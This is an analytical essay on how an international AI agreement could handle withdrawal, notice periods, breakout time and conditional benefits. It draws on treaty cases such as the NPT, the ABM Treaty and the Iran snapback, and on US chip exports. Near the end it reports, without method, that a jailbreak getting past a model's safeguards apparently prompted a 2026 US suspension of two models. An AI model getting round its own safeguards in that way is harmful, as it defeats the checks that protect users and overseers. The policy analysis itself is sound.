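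A state that uses Article 60 must notify the other parties and wait three months for objections, except in cases of special urgency. It can also lose the right to object if it knows about a breach but behaves as though it had accepted it. This could be awkward in an AI agreement, because inspectors may need to keep a tip secret until a second source confirms it. A government in that position would be wise to record privately that it has not accepted the breach, and to object formally as soon as it can without exposing the source.

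AI changes every few months, so a state might try to leave an agreement under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which covers fundamental changes of circumstances. The article is very narrow. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the duties they still have to perform. Finke suggests that a state outside the agreement might meet this test by gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. But any competent negotiator would foresee that danger, and if the treaty mentioned it, it would be hard to call unforeseen. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's argument that changed circumstances let it leave a treaty on building dams, even though communism had collapsed since Hungary signed it.

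### The parts of a withdrawal clause

Helfer finds that exit clauses are widespread, appearing in treaties on human rights, trade, the environment and arms control. They differ in how much they restrict the state that leaves. A clause can limit the reasons for leaving, require notice, impose special duties during the notice period, and keep some duties in force after the state has left.

Arms control treaties tend to let a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. Because the party itself decides, this condition seldom prevents withdrawal. But the government does have to give a reason. Under the NPT it must give that reason to the UN Security Council, so even a ruler who never has to explain his decisions at home would have to explain this one.

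The notice period for withdrawal is three months in the NPT and New START, six months in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, and a year in the Outer Space Treaty. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) treats notice periods and approval rules as ways of preventing opportunism. A four-month notice period would fall at the 28th percentile of the 86 international agreements analysed in *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010), so most of those agreements give the other parties more time to prepare.

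Some treaties also forbid withdrawal for the first few years. The Paris Agreement on climate change allowed no notice of withdrawal until three years after it took effect, and then required a further year's wait. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but it could not do so until 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the election, and his successor rejoined within months. A long delay gives voters in an accountable state a chance to reverse the decision. In a weakly accountable state, the ruler who gave notice will probably still be in power when the notice period ends, so the delay mainly gives other countries time to prepare.

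Most exit clauses add no duties during the notice period, so a departing state only has to follow the ordinary rules until the last day, and it can use the time to prepare for what the treaty forbids. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, limited battleships to 35,000 tons and required two years' notice from any party that wanted to end it. Japan gave notice in December 1934. The treaty banned building larger ships but not designing them, and Japanese designers spent the two years planning battleships of more than 60,000 tons. An AI company could likewise use a notice period to prepare data, test code on small models and recruit staff, so that it could start a huge training run as soon as the period ended.

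Once a state has left a treaty, it no longer has to carry out its obligations unless the treaty provides otherwise. Helfer notes that leaving does not excuse violations committed before the exit. Negotiators can also write duties that continue after a state leaves. The Energy Charter Treaty protects existing foreign investments for twenty years after a country leaves, so Italy, which left in 2016, remains exposed to claims from earlier investors until 2036. An AI agreement could similarly require a former member to keep protecting foreign model weights and confidential inspection reports. The other members would still need some way to enforce those duties against a government that no longer wanted to cooperate.

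Under the *Vienna Convention*, a state that withdraws from a treaty must leave all of it unless the text permits partial withdrawal. An AI agreement might benefit from permitting this. A democracy that objected to sharing surveillance-related research with a repressive member could then stop doing so but still observe the compute limit and answer the emergency line.

### Why an exit should cost something, but not too much

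Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner explained in 2001 how an escape clause can make an agreement last longer if using it carries a penalty. They studied trade agreements, in which governments face unpredictable surges of domestic pressure. An escape clause lets a government temporarily suspend an obligation, whereas a withdrawal clause lets it leave the agreement altogether.

Suppose a government would gain 2 from ignoring an obligation in an ordinary year and 10 in a crisis, but would lose 8 to retaliation if it broke the agreement. Without an escape clause, it complies in ordinary years and breaks the agreement in a crisis. If it can instead suspend the obligation for a penalty of 5, it will do so in a crisis and the agreement survives. This works only if the penalty is between 2 and 8. With a smaller penalty, the government would suspend the obligation every year. With a larger one, it would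 still break the agreement in a crisis, because it would lose less from retaliation than from suspending lawfully.

The argument applies best to AI where a lapse can be reversed. A state at war might pay a penalty to postpone inspections of a military data centre for a month, provided its chips stayed switched off. The argument applies poorly to the compute limit itself, because a state could use a year without the limit to train a model that it would keep afterwards, whereas a temporary tariff leaves nothing comparable behind.

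Weak accountability also makes the penalty for escape harder to set. A ruler who can shift four-fifths of the burden onto the public bears only 1 of a penalty of 5, so in the example he would escape in ordinary years too. A penalty large enough to deter him could severely harm the public.

### Four months or twelve

The two most developed proposals for an exit clause in an AI agreement both use the "extraordinary events" formula, but they guard against different dangers.

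Finke proposes four months' notice to address the fear that members will hold themselves back while an outsider catches up. If a state outside the agreement has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit, he wants members to be able to free themselves before it can finish a building to house them. According to figures he takes from the research group Epoch AI, the fastest planned gigawatt-scale data centre would take 12 months to build, while the fastest completed frontier data centre took about four. He adds that the notice period may need revision if construction speeds up, and that it assumes the members cannot reliably predict or prevent the outsider's purchases.

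Finke would leave out a withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, and he points to the disputed uses of such clauses in the NPT and the ABM Treaty. His four-month notice period therefore protects a member that needs to leave. He did not base it on how long the remaining members would need to respond to a dangerous departure.

Article XV of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires 12 months' notice. During that time, the departing state must help the others certify that it will be unable to develop, train or run dangerous AI. It must place its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment under control approved by the Executive Council, or make them permanently unusable. After it leaves, the others may still act against it if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. They may use sabotage, seizure of chips and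 military strikes, although under the draft, force is a last resort and sanctions would normally come first.

| | Finke | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Danger behind the notice period | An outsider overtakes the members | The departing state builds dangerous AI |
| Notice | 4 months | 12 months |
| Extra duties during notice | None proposed | Give up large chip clusters and chip-making equipment |
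| Position after exit | Free of the limit | Still open to sanctions, sabotage or force |

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties. They want barriers to withdrawal because one departure could set off others. In their notes, they also mention stronger barriers, such as remote switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's chips, or placing important data centres in third countries.

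Article XV addresses the dilemma by making withdrawal nearly impossible for every member. A democracy that left because a partner was abusing its own citizens would have to surrender its data centres, just as an aggressor would. Withdrawal would therefore be a poor remedy for a cautious member, which might do better to suspend cooperation with that partner under a separate provision.

Article XV may fail to restrain a state whose ruler wants to build superintelligence, which is the kind of state it most needs to restrain. He would lose his chips by complying, so he has little reason to do so. He could train in secret, or announce his departure and keep the chips. The threat of force might deter him if his country is small, but it is much less believable against China or the United States, which both have nuclear weapons. The UN Charter, which prevails over other treaties, also bans most uses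 of force, and lawyers disagree about how far a state may strike first in self-defence.

The founders have a further advantage because each has a veto on the Executive Council. If China gave notice, it would apparently remain on the Council for the next 12 months and could delay the removal of its chips for months by rejecting every proposed destination. The agreement would still require it to make any chips that stayed in China unusable.

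*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids this problem. Its withdrawal article is almost the same, but it gives supervision to an international agency whose 15-member council decides most matters by majority, so a departing state could not block those decisions alone. Before approving any transfer of chip-making equipment, the agency would also consider the risk that the buyer might leave the treaty. This is a sensible precaution with a weakly accountable buyer, since refusing to send a machine is far easier than recovering one from a government that has withdrawn.

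### Notice, breakout time and response time

Whether a notice period is long enough depends on breakout time and response time. Breakout time is how long a state needs, after it stops complying, to gain the capability the agreement was meant to prevent. Response time is how long the other parties need to stop that state or protect themselves, for example by agreeing on sanctions, strengthening their defences or restarting their own training.

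If the departing state obeys the rules until its notice ends, the others have the notice period plus the breakout time to respond. If it starts a forbidden run on the day it gives notice, they have only the breakout time. The table shows how many months after giving notice the state would have the dangerous model. It assumes that building a data centre takes four months, training the model takes three, and obtaining and housing a new supply of chips takes 24.

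| Position of the departing state | Breakout time | It obeys 4 months' notice | It obeys 12 months' notice | It ignores the notice period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips installed and ready | 3 | 7 | 15 | 3 |
| Chips in storage, no building yet | 7 | 11 | 19 | 7 |
| No advanced chips | 27 | 31 | 39 | 27 |

If the other parties need ten months to respond to a withdrawal, they have enough time when the withdrawing state has no chips, even if it ignores the notice period. If the state has chips in storage, they have enough time only if it obeys the notice period. If its chips are already installed, they have enough time only if it obeys a notice period of at least seven months, and they are seven months short if it ignores the notice period altogether.

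A notice period gives the other parties the least protection when they need it most, because it is one more promise by a government that is giving up its earlier ones. If the chips are in the state's own buildings, it can break this promise just by issuing new instructions. Inspectors might see a forbidden training run begin, but the other parties would then have three months to complete a response that takes them ten. If the state had secretly started the run two months before giving notice, they would have only one month.

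A longer notice period may shorten the breakout time that follows. If training methods kept becoming three times as efficient each year, a run that takes three months at the start of a 12-month notice period would take one month at the end. The other parties would then have 13 months between the notice and the end of the run, instead of 15. Limits on research could slow this progress if the departing state still obeyed them.

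Scher and colleagues considered destroying existing chips and stopping the production of new ones, which would lengthen breakout time because a rogue state would first have to learn to make its own chips. They doubted this was worth losing the benefits of existing AI, because they thought members could track chips and check how they are used. But tracking mainly helps the other members detect when a breakout begins. If three months is too short for them to respond, they need fewer chips in the untrusted state, a way to disable those chips, or a faster response.

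Member states could respond faster to a withdrawal by agreeing on penalties in advance and keeping a plan ready to restart their own training. But a state that can restart training within days also has a very short breakout time, so its rivals might mistake the plan for preparation to leave.

### North Korea's two withdrawals

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In early 1993 the IAEA demanded to inspect two sites where it suspected North Korea had hidden nuclear waste that could reveal how much plutonium the country had made. North Korea gave notice on 12 March that it would leave the treaty. On 11 June, after talks with American officials and one day before the three-month notice period ended, it suspended its withdrawal. A 1994 agreement then froze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors.

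The notice period gave the governments time to negotiate, but it also gave North Korea a deadline it could use to pressure them. Helfer observes that states often threaten to leave in order to gain influence. The United States pressed for changes at the International Labour Organization and UNESCO by leaving or threatening to leave, and the Soviet Union and its allies left several UN bodies in the 1950s and later returned. An indispensable member of an AI agreement could give notice for the same purpose and cancel it once the others had made concessions.

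The 1994 agreement collapsed in late 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it declared that its withdrawal from the treaty would take effect the next day, because it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. The *Vienna Convention* lets a state revoke a notice before it takes effect but has no rule for pausing one and resuming it a decade later. Many governments do not recognise the withdrawal, according to Finke, and the United States considers North Korea still in violation of the treaty.

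The legal argument made little practical difference. About 8,000 spent fuel rods, containing enough plutonium for several bombs, had been under seal at the Yongbyon nuclear site since 1994. The 1994 agreement provided for their removal from the country, but only at a later stage, which was never reached. Once the inspectors had gone, North Korea could extract the plutonium, and it tested a bomb in October 2006. The Security Council then imposed sanctions, but North Korea kept its weapons.

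North Korea's fuel rods were the equivalent of installed chips in an AI agreement. If the country had served another three months' notice in 2003, it would still have had the rods at the end. An AI agreement could require a state that cancels its notice to start again from the first day if it later decides to withdraw. The more serious loophole would remain, because a state with the material on its territory could serve the full notice and still keep it.

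### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and New START

The United States followed the withdrawal rules when it left the ABM Treaty, which had limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles since 1972. President George W. Bush gave six months' notice in December 2001, arguing that the treaty prevented the United States from developing defences against attacks by terrorists or hostile smaller states. Russia called the decision a mistake. After the withdrawal took effect in June 2002, Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II, a separate treaty on long-range missiles that had never entered into force.

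Work on a missile defence site in Alaska began within days of the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in June 2002, but the first interceptor was not installed in its silo until July 2004. The first handful of interceptors could not have stopped an attack by Russia's large arsenal, so Russia had ample time to respond. A training run on chips that are already installed would give the other side much less time and might leave nothing for satellites to photograph.

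Domestic checks did little to slow the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Thirty-two House members sued to stop President Bush from leaving without the consent of Congress, and a federal judge dismissed the case in December 2002. Bush had used a clause in the treaty, so voters could hardly punish him for breaking his word. Domestic accountability can discourage a leader from cheating on a treaty without discouraging him from leaving it.

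In February 2023, President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START, rather than giving notice of withdrawal. Russia alleged that the United States had not complied with the treaty, but said it would continue to respect the limits on warheads and launchers. The treaty had no provision for suspension, and the American government called the move legally invalid. Inspections had already stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia had refused to resume them. The United States later withheld some of its own data in response to the suspension.

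Suspension gave Russia several advantages over withdrawal. It took effect at once, Russia could reverse it, and the limits on American weapons formally remained. Under the Vienna Convention, states that lawfully suspend a treaty must avoid acts that would obstruct its resumption, but that rule is vague enough to permit a great deal.

The same move could be worse in an AI agreement. A government could announce that it was suspending inspections but would still observe the compute limit, and its chips would keep running with nobody watching. A useful rule in the treaty draft from If Anyone Builds It requires owners to switch off their chips if the agency cannot verify that the chips are doing only permitted work. Inspectors must be able to confirm that the chips stay off. Members could add that a government which keeps inspectors out for more than a few days has given notice of withdrawal.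 They could then respond without first debating whether "suspension" had any legal meaning.

### Exits by accountable states

Democracies have left many treaties too. After leaving the ABM Treaty, the United States used exit clauses to leave the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, citing Russian violations, and the Paris Agreement for a second time in January 2026. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland used the exit clause in the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, giving six months' notice, because they feared a Russian attack.

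North Korea and Russia, by contrast, avoided their notice periods. The record is too small and too mixed to show that accountable states leave properly and others do not. Nazi Germany and imperial Japan gave notice in 1933 that they were leaving the League of Nations, which required two years' notice. Ukraine, which has an elected government, announced in 2025 that it was suspending the mine treaty, whose withdrawal clause does not release a state at war. In several of these cases, the government's military situation explains its choice of method at least as well as its accountability does.

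An accountable state can, however, credibly make it harder for itself to leave. A 2023 American law forbids the president to leave NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. A similar law for an AI agreement would reassure the other members to the extent that they expected American courts and legislators to enforce it. A weakly accountable state could copy the text, but its legislature would probably approve a leader's decision to leave. Both houses of Russia's parliament approved the suspension of New START the day after Putin announced it.

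## Benefits made conditional on conduct

A ruler who can withdraw his country from a treaty on his own may still stay in if leaving would mean losing something he wants. The other members can offer him chips, access to their AI models, a share of profits or relief from sanctions, and keep the right to end these benefits if he breaks the rules. Political scientists call this conditionality. In the compliance model, it raises *c*, the value of the cooperation that a state loses if it cheats.

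### The parts of a condition

An offer to help "responsible" partners is too vague to change anyone's behaviour. Both sides need to know what the benefit is, what conduct earns it, what evidence counts, who judges the evidence, what the penalty is and how the recipient can regain what it lost. For example, members might let a Gulf state buy 10,000 advanced chips a year as long as nobody on its territory trains a model above the agreed limit. Inspectors would gather the evidence and a panel from five other countries would judge it. Shipments would stop after a violation and resume after six months of satisfactory inspections.

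A weakness in one part of a conditional benefit can undermine the whole arrangement. If the required conduct is vague, the supplier can claim a violation whenever it wants a concession. If the evidence comes from the recipient's own ministry, the condition is little more reliable than a promise. If whoever judges compliance also sells the chips, they may overlook violations to protect their sales.

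When negotiators make benefits conditional, they probably most often neglect to settle how a state that changes its conduct will regain them. The US Congress passed the Jackson–Vanik amendment in 1974, mainly to help Soviet Jews leave. It denied normal trade status to communist countries that restricted emigration. Russia stopped restricting emigration in the early 1990s, but Congress did not release it from the law until 2012. Russia lost little trade in the meantime because American presidents kept the penalty from taking effect, but its officials still had reason to conclude that meeting an American condition did not remove it.

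### Conditions on safety and conditions on rights

Safety conditions cover matters like the size of training runs, the protection of model weights and incident reporting. Other conditions concern human rights or domestic institutions, such as whether police use AI against protesters or whether judges can rule against the government. Amodei's June coalition would require both kinds.

The best argument for making benefits conditional on a state's treatment of its own people, as well as on its safety compliance, is that a state can keep every safety rule and still use what it receives against its people. Freer institutions would also make violations easier to detect. Voters in the supplying countries may not tolerate an agreement that sends chips to a government that jails its critics.

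The main argument against tying a safety agreement to domestic reform is that the ruler may refuse both. He could accept a limit on training runs but reject a package that also requires a free press, because a free press could threaten his hold on power. The Soviet Union rejected a trade agreement with the United States in January 1975 because Congress had tied it to emigration, and Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975. It rose to about 51,000 in 1979, when Moscow wanted better relations, so the pressure may have had some effect later. Arms control talks, which Congress had not tied to emigration, continued throughout.

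Tying one benefit to several conditions can also leave a government that has broken one condition with no reason to meet the others. Suppose a benefit is worth 10 and any violation forfeits all of it. A government that has lost the benefit for arresting journalists has no further reason to respect the compute limit. The members could instead make 7 depend on the compute limit and 3 on the treatment of journalists. The government would still have 7 to lose after the arrests, although 3 might be too little to prevent them.

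A supplier could also attach a narrower condition to what it supplies, such as forbidding the police to use its chips. The ruler would then not have to accept independent courts. But inspectors would have difficulty enforcing the ban, since facial recognition needs little computing power and the police could run it on other machines.

### How leverage runs down

A supplier can withhold only what it has not yet delivered. If a benefit is worth 10 over five years and the supplier delivers 8 at the start, it has 2 left to withhold. If it instead delivers equal amounts each year, it still has 8 left after the first delivery. The table compares these schedules with one in which most of the benefit comes at the end.

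| Payments made | Left to withhold: 8 first, then 0.5 a year | Left to withhold: 2 a year | Left to withhold: 1 a year, then 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the compliance model, a ruler who would gain 3 by cheating and has a 0.75 chance of being detected must have at least 4 at stake to be deterred. If he would lose nothing else, equal payments deter him until the fourth payment. The large first delivery no longer deters him once it arrives, while the large final payment deters him until he receives it.

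The supplier also has to subtract what the partner could obtain elsewhere from what it stands to lose. If a rival supplier could replace 60% of the undelivered benefit, the partner stands to lose only 40% of each figure in the table. After the first equal payment, the partner would lose 3.2 instead of 8, and even under the schedule with the large final payment it would lose only 3.6. Neither loss is enough to deter a gain of 3, so the availability of a good substitute can matter more than the payment schedule.

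Delaying the benefits also shifts risk to the recipient, who has to comply for four years and trust the supplier to hand over the 6 at the end. A ruler who doubts the supplier will do so will ask for more at the start.

A supplier loses leverage more slowly by delivering chips than by making a single gift of money, because chips age and the recipient wants the next generation. But installed chips keep working after shipments stop, and whether anyone can recover or disable them is a separate question. A supplier that instead provides access to a model on its own computers loses almost no leverage, since it can end that access on any day.

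### The snapback in the Iran nuclear deal

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and close inspection by the IAEA. The United States, the European Union and the UN lifted many of their sanctions in return. Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China were also parties to the deal.

Western governments worried that Iran would cheat once sanctions were lifted, and that Russia or China would veto new ones. Under Security Council Resolution 2231, any participant in the nuclear deal could notify the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance". The earlier UN sanctions would then return unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to continue the relief. A Western permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing that resolution, and Russia and China could not use their vetoes to prevent it. This procedure, known as snapback, was due to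 expire on 18 October 2025.

The United States was the first party to abandon the Iran nuclear deal. President Trump withdrew in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions, although IAEA inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits. European governments tried to preserve some of the deal's benefit to Iran through a special trade channel, but companies feared losing the American market, and the channel completed only one transaction. Iran kept to the limits for about another year and then exceeded them step by step. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, compared with the deal's ceiling of 3.67%.

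In August 2020 the United States tried to use the snapback. Thirteen of the other 14 Council members objected that the United States was no longer a participant because it had left the deal. Washington announced in September that the UN sanctions were back, but almost nobody applied them, and the Biden administration dropped the claim in February 2021.

Britain, France and Germany could still trigger the procedure but held back for years, partly because doing so would end what remained of the deal. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA. The three governments offered to delay the snapback if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. They were not satisfied with its response and notified the Council on 28 August, seven weeks before their power expired.

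On 19 September a resolution to continue the sanctions relief received four votes out of 15. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also received four votes. The UN sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time.

Iran, Russia and China called the step invalid. They argued that the Europeans had not completed the deal's dispute procedure and had broken their own commitments by failing to deliver the promised economic benefits. The Europeans replied that they had started the procedure in January 2020 and that Iran's violations were obvious. Their legal case was stronger than that of the United States in 2020, because they had never left the deal and Resolution 2231 refers to what a participant "believes". But Russia and China maintain that the resolution expired in October 2025, and UN sanctions depend on governments to apply them.

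The snapback worked in that no veto could keep the relief in place, but it did not restore Iran's compliance. Iran agreed with the IAEA in September 2025 on a way to resume inspections but cancelled the arrangement in November, and in 2026 the United States went to war with Iran. By late 2025 Iran had the knowledge and equipment to enrich uranium and, by the IAEA's estimate from before the bombing, more than 400 kilograms already enriched to 60%. It had also been under severe American sanctions since 2018, so the UN measures took away less than they would have in 2016.

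An AI agreement could use a snapback if the benefit were relief from an existing penalty. For example, the United States could relax its chip controls on China while China accepted inspections, and the controls could return automatically after a serious violation unless most members voted otherwise. China would want the same protection against an American breach. It would also want a remedy if Washington restored the controls while China was complying. Resolution 2231 gave Iran only a weak remedy of this kind, permission to stop complying as well. Restored controls would block new chips but would not affect those China already had.

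### American chips in the Gulf

American chip exports to the Gulf monarchies show how conditions work when the recipient has few domestic checks and no comparable alternative supplier. The exports fall under commercial and security deals whose published terms do not limit training runs or require safety tests.

The United States had restricted large exports of AI chips to the Gulf because it feared they would reach China. In May 2025 it agreed on a technology framework with the United Arab Emirates. Reuters reported at the time that the Emirates might import 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, the country's state-backed AI company. The Commerce Department gave the first approvals in November 2025, letting G42 and Humain, its Saudi counterpart, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips on condition that they met security and reporting requirements.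 For G42, that was about a third of what it had reportedly hoped to receive every year.

Chips approved for export may not have been delivered, and the public record of deliveries is incomplete. Microsoft said in November 2025 that its data centres in the Emirates had accumulated computing power equal to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips under licences from the Biden administration. The chips in those data centres remained under an American company's control, unlike the ones approved for G42.

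In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, moved the United Arab Emirates into a group that includes close American allies (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates Under the Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Emirati government agencies and eight American companies operating in the country, including Microsoft and OpenAI, can now receive advanced chips without a licence. G42 and its cloud division Core42 have the same right only until 6 April 2027. Unless they "become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to keep it.

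BIS gives reasons for this treatment that have little to do with AI. It cites Emirati help against Iran, including in the war of 2026, and over $1 trillion of investment in the United States. It also credits the Emirates with good export controls and keeps an export control officer in the country to watch for diversion. Besides chips, the benefits ease access for some military goods and for items that the United States controls because police might misuse them, although other restrictions may still block some of those. An unaccountable government has therefore gained easier access, through cooperation in a war, to goods that the United States controls partly to protect human rights.

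It is unclear what the US requires of G42. *Will G42 become a US company?* (EnterpriseAM, 2026) reports that export control experts had never seen such a requirement and did not know how to satisfy it. G42 might only have to register in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority of its shares. According to the article, the US government may want a checkpoint in case technology leaks to China, something to bargain with, or a stake in the company. Only the first motive would make the deadline a security condition.

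Becoming an American company would also damage part of G42's business. G42 offers customers "sovereign AI", meaning computing under their own legal control, but American investigators with a warrant can demand data from an American company wherever the data is stored.

Saudi Arabia has a less secure arrangement than the Emirates. In EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026), political economist June Park contrasts the Emirates' standing status with the Saudi licence, which the United States can revoke for a particular product or user. She suggests that the Emirates' closer defence ties and the BIS officer may explain some of the difference. Links to China do not clearly explain the difference. G42 has divested from the Chinese company Huawei, but Emirati state funds still invest in China, and Huawei has run a cloud service in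 Saudi Arabia since 2023.

Qatar received a much larger approval on 23 November 2026, for 300,000 advanced chips. Up to 200,000 of them will go to American-owned data centres in Qatar and the rest to a state-owned company, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026).

| | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest stated approval for a local company | 35,000 GB300 equivalents (2025), then licence-free access (2026) | 35,000 GB300 equivalents (2025) | About 100,000 chips (2026) |
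| Form of the permission | Standing status for named buyers | Revocable licence | Export approval |
| Next test | Expiry for G42 and Core42 on 6 April 2027 | Any review of the licence | Deliveries under the approval |

The United States has considerable leverage for now because no rival chip matches Nvidia's best for training, and AMD and Qualcomm need the same American approvals. Core42 is also expanding data centres in New York and Minneapolis, where American authorities could act against it without Abu Dhabi's help.

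But the Emirates also have leverage over the United States. They have promised to invest $1.4 trillion there and already own parts of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft, which has influence in Washington, has invested in G42. American military bases in the Emirates have become more important since the war with Iran began. An American official who found a violation would have to weigh all this before stopping a shipment.

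The decision-maker is not independent either. Under the July rule, the Commerce Secretary decides on applications after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. An Abu Dhabi company bought 49% of the Trump family's cryptocurrency business in a $500 million deal, and Democratic lawmakers have asked whether this influenced the chip approvals, though they have not shown that it did. Even so, recipients have less reason to meet a condition if they think they can win approval by other means.

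In November 2026 the United States also began to regulate what happens to the chips after delivery. BIS (2026) announced a rule meant to stop companies from evading export controls by renting computing power in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence when it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives a Chinese-headquartered company more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. A data centre operator that starts providing such access later must also obtain permission, even though the chips are already installed.

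This keeps the condition in force after delivery, as a safety agreement would need. The evidence will come largely from the data centres' own customer records. A state-owned operator in a country without independent auditors could keep two sets of records, and BIS might have to rely on intelligence to find out.

### Incentives for states outside an agreement

Conditional benefits could also restrain countries that never join. In Forethought's plan for a joint AI project, an outside state that stops training frontier models is "in good standing". It gets cheap but restricted access to the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, a share of the equity, and a promise that the members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that keeps training loses these benefits, and members would press chip-producing countries outside the project not to supply it.

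The equity is a weak incentive for China, the state that matters most. The plan reserves 10% of the equity for countries in good standing, half divided equally and half by population. If nearly every country qualified, China would receive about 0.9% of the total and the Emirates about 0.03%. Even a small share might be worth a great deal if the project transformed the world economy, but China would have to give up its own frontier models to get it. Access and trade are probably stronger incentives.

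Members deliver model access and yearly profits gradually, so they do not lose their leverage after one large shipment. The promise about sovereignty is more troubling. If members make it only to states that obey, other states may reasonably see this as a threat, which would give them more reason to build their own AI in secret.

MIRI describes a similar mixture of benefits and penalties for its proposed agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. Countries that join could use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial work, and poorer ones would receive technical help and a contribution to the cost of monitoring. Countries that stay out would lose access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Members would also ban imports of AI services from those countries, since companies that avoid the cost of safety rules could otherwise undercut those that obey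 them. If a country with many chips still refused to join, members could impose sanctions and visa bans.

Sharing supervised clusters with a weakly accountable partner is better than selling it chips, because the partner gets computing power but no stockpile, and the members can refuse jobs that track dissidents. MIRI expects outsiders' existing chips to wear out and become obsolete, so a ban on new ones would gradually become more effective. It acknowledges that better training methods counteract this effect.

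MIRI offers North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can treat countries that seek dangerous technology, but neither is very encouraging. Sanctions greatly harmed both countries, yet North Korea still built nuclear weapons, and Iran came much closer to having them after it lost the benefits of the 2015 deal. Sanctions may have discouraged other countries from trying, though this is harder to observe. With superintelligence, even one failure of deterrence might be too many.

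### Why suppliers often do not carry out their threats

A supplier that stops a benefit usually hurts itself too. Its companies lose sales, and it may lose military bases or the partner's help with other problems. If a supplier would lose 4 units of value by stopping chip shipments and expects to gain only 3 from the partner's improved conduct, it will probably find a reason to continue shipping. A partner that can work this out will not take the threat to stop seriously.

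In 2013, American law barred most aid to governments that had taken power in a military coup. When the Egyptian army removed the elected president that year, the Obama administration avoided applying the law by declining to decide whether a coup had taken place. It withheld some weapons that October but released them in 2015, although Egypt's government was no more democratic. Egypt controls the Suez Canal and has a peace treaty with Israel, and American officials did not want to put either at risk.

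The giver may also have its own reasons to keep paying. The economist Paul Collier noted that Kenya had sold the same agricultural reform to the World Bank four times in 15 years. The Bank's staff had money to lend, and an unfinished reform could become the condition for another loan.

In other cases the partner has a vote that the supplier needs. The European Union froze billions of euros for Hungary in 2022 over corruption and the independence of its courts. In December 2023 the European Commission released about €10 billion, the day before a summit at which Hungary was threatening to block membership talks with Ukraine. The Commission said Hungary had passed the necessary judicial reforms, which was partly true, but many members of the European Parliament suspected a trade. China would have far more opportunities for such trades if it could veto decisions made under an AI agreement.

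A threat can work without being carried out. If a partner complies because it believes the threat, the supplier never has to act, so a list of imposed penalties leaves out the most successful threats. Outsiders have difficulty telling these threats from empty ones.

Threats of smaller penalties are easier to believe. The supplier loses little by delaying one shipment for a month, and officials can repeat or lengthen the delay. The Iran snapback could only restore all the UN sanctions together, which helps explain why the Europeans waited so long to use it. Members could also agree that benefits stop unless an inspection body confirms compliance every six months. A government that wanted to protect its partner would then have to arrange a vote to continue the benefits, instead of simply doing nothing.

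### The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026

Recipients must also believe that the benefit will continue if they comply. On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply.

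The government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable's safeguards. It said the jailbreak had revealed only minor software flaws that other companies' models could also find. Anthropic had a commercial interest in defending its product, and Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) points out that the affair threatened the company's reputation for safety just as it was preparing to sell shares to the public. But the government published no evidence that would let a foreign customer judge who was right.

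Close allies fared no better than other countries. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web (2026), and NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency lost access without notice. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called this a result of relying too much on certain models. A European Commission spokesman told Euronews that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners, The Decoder reported.

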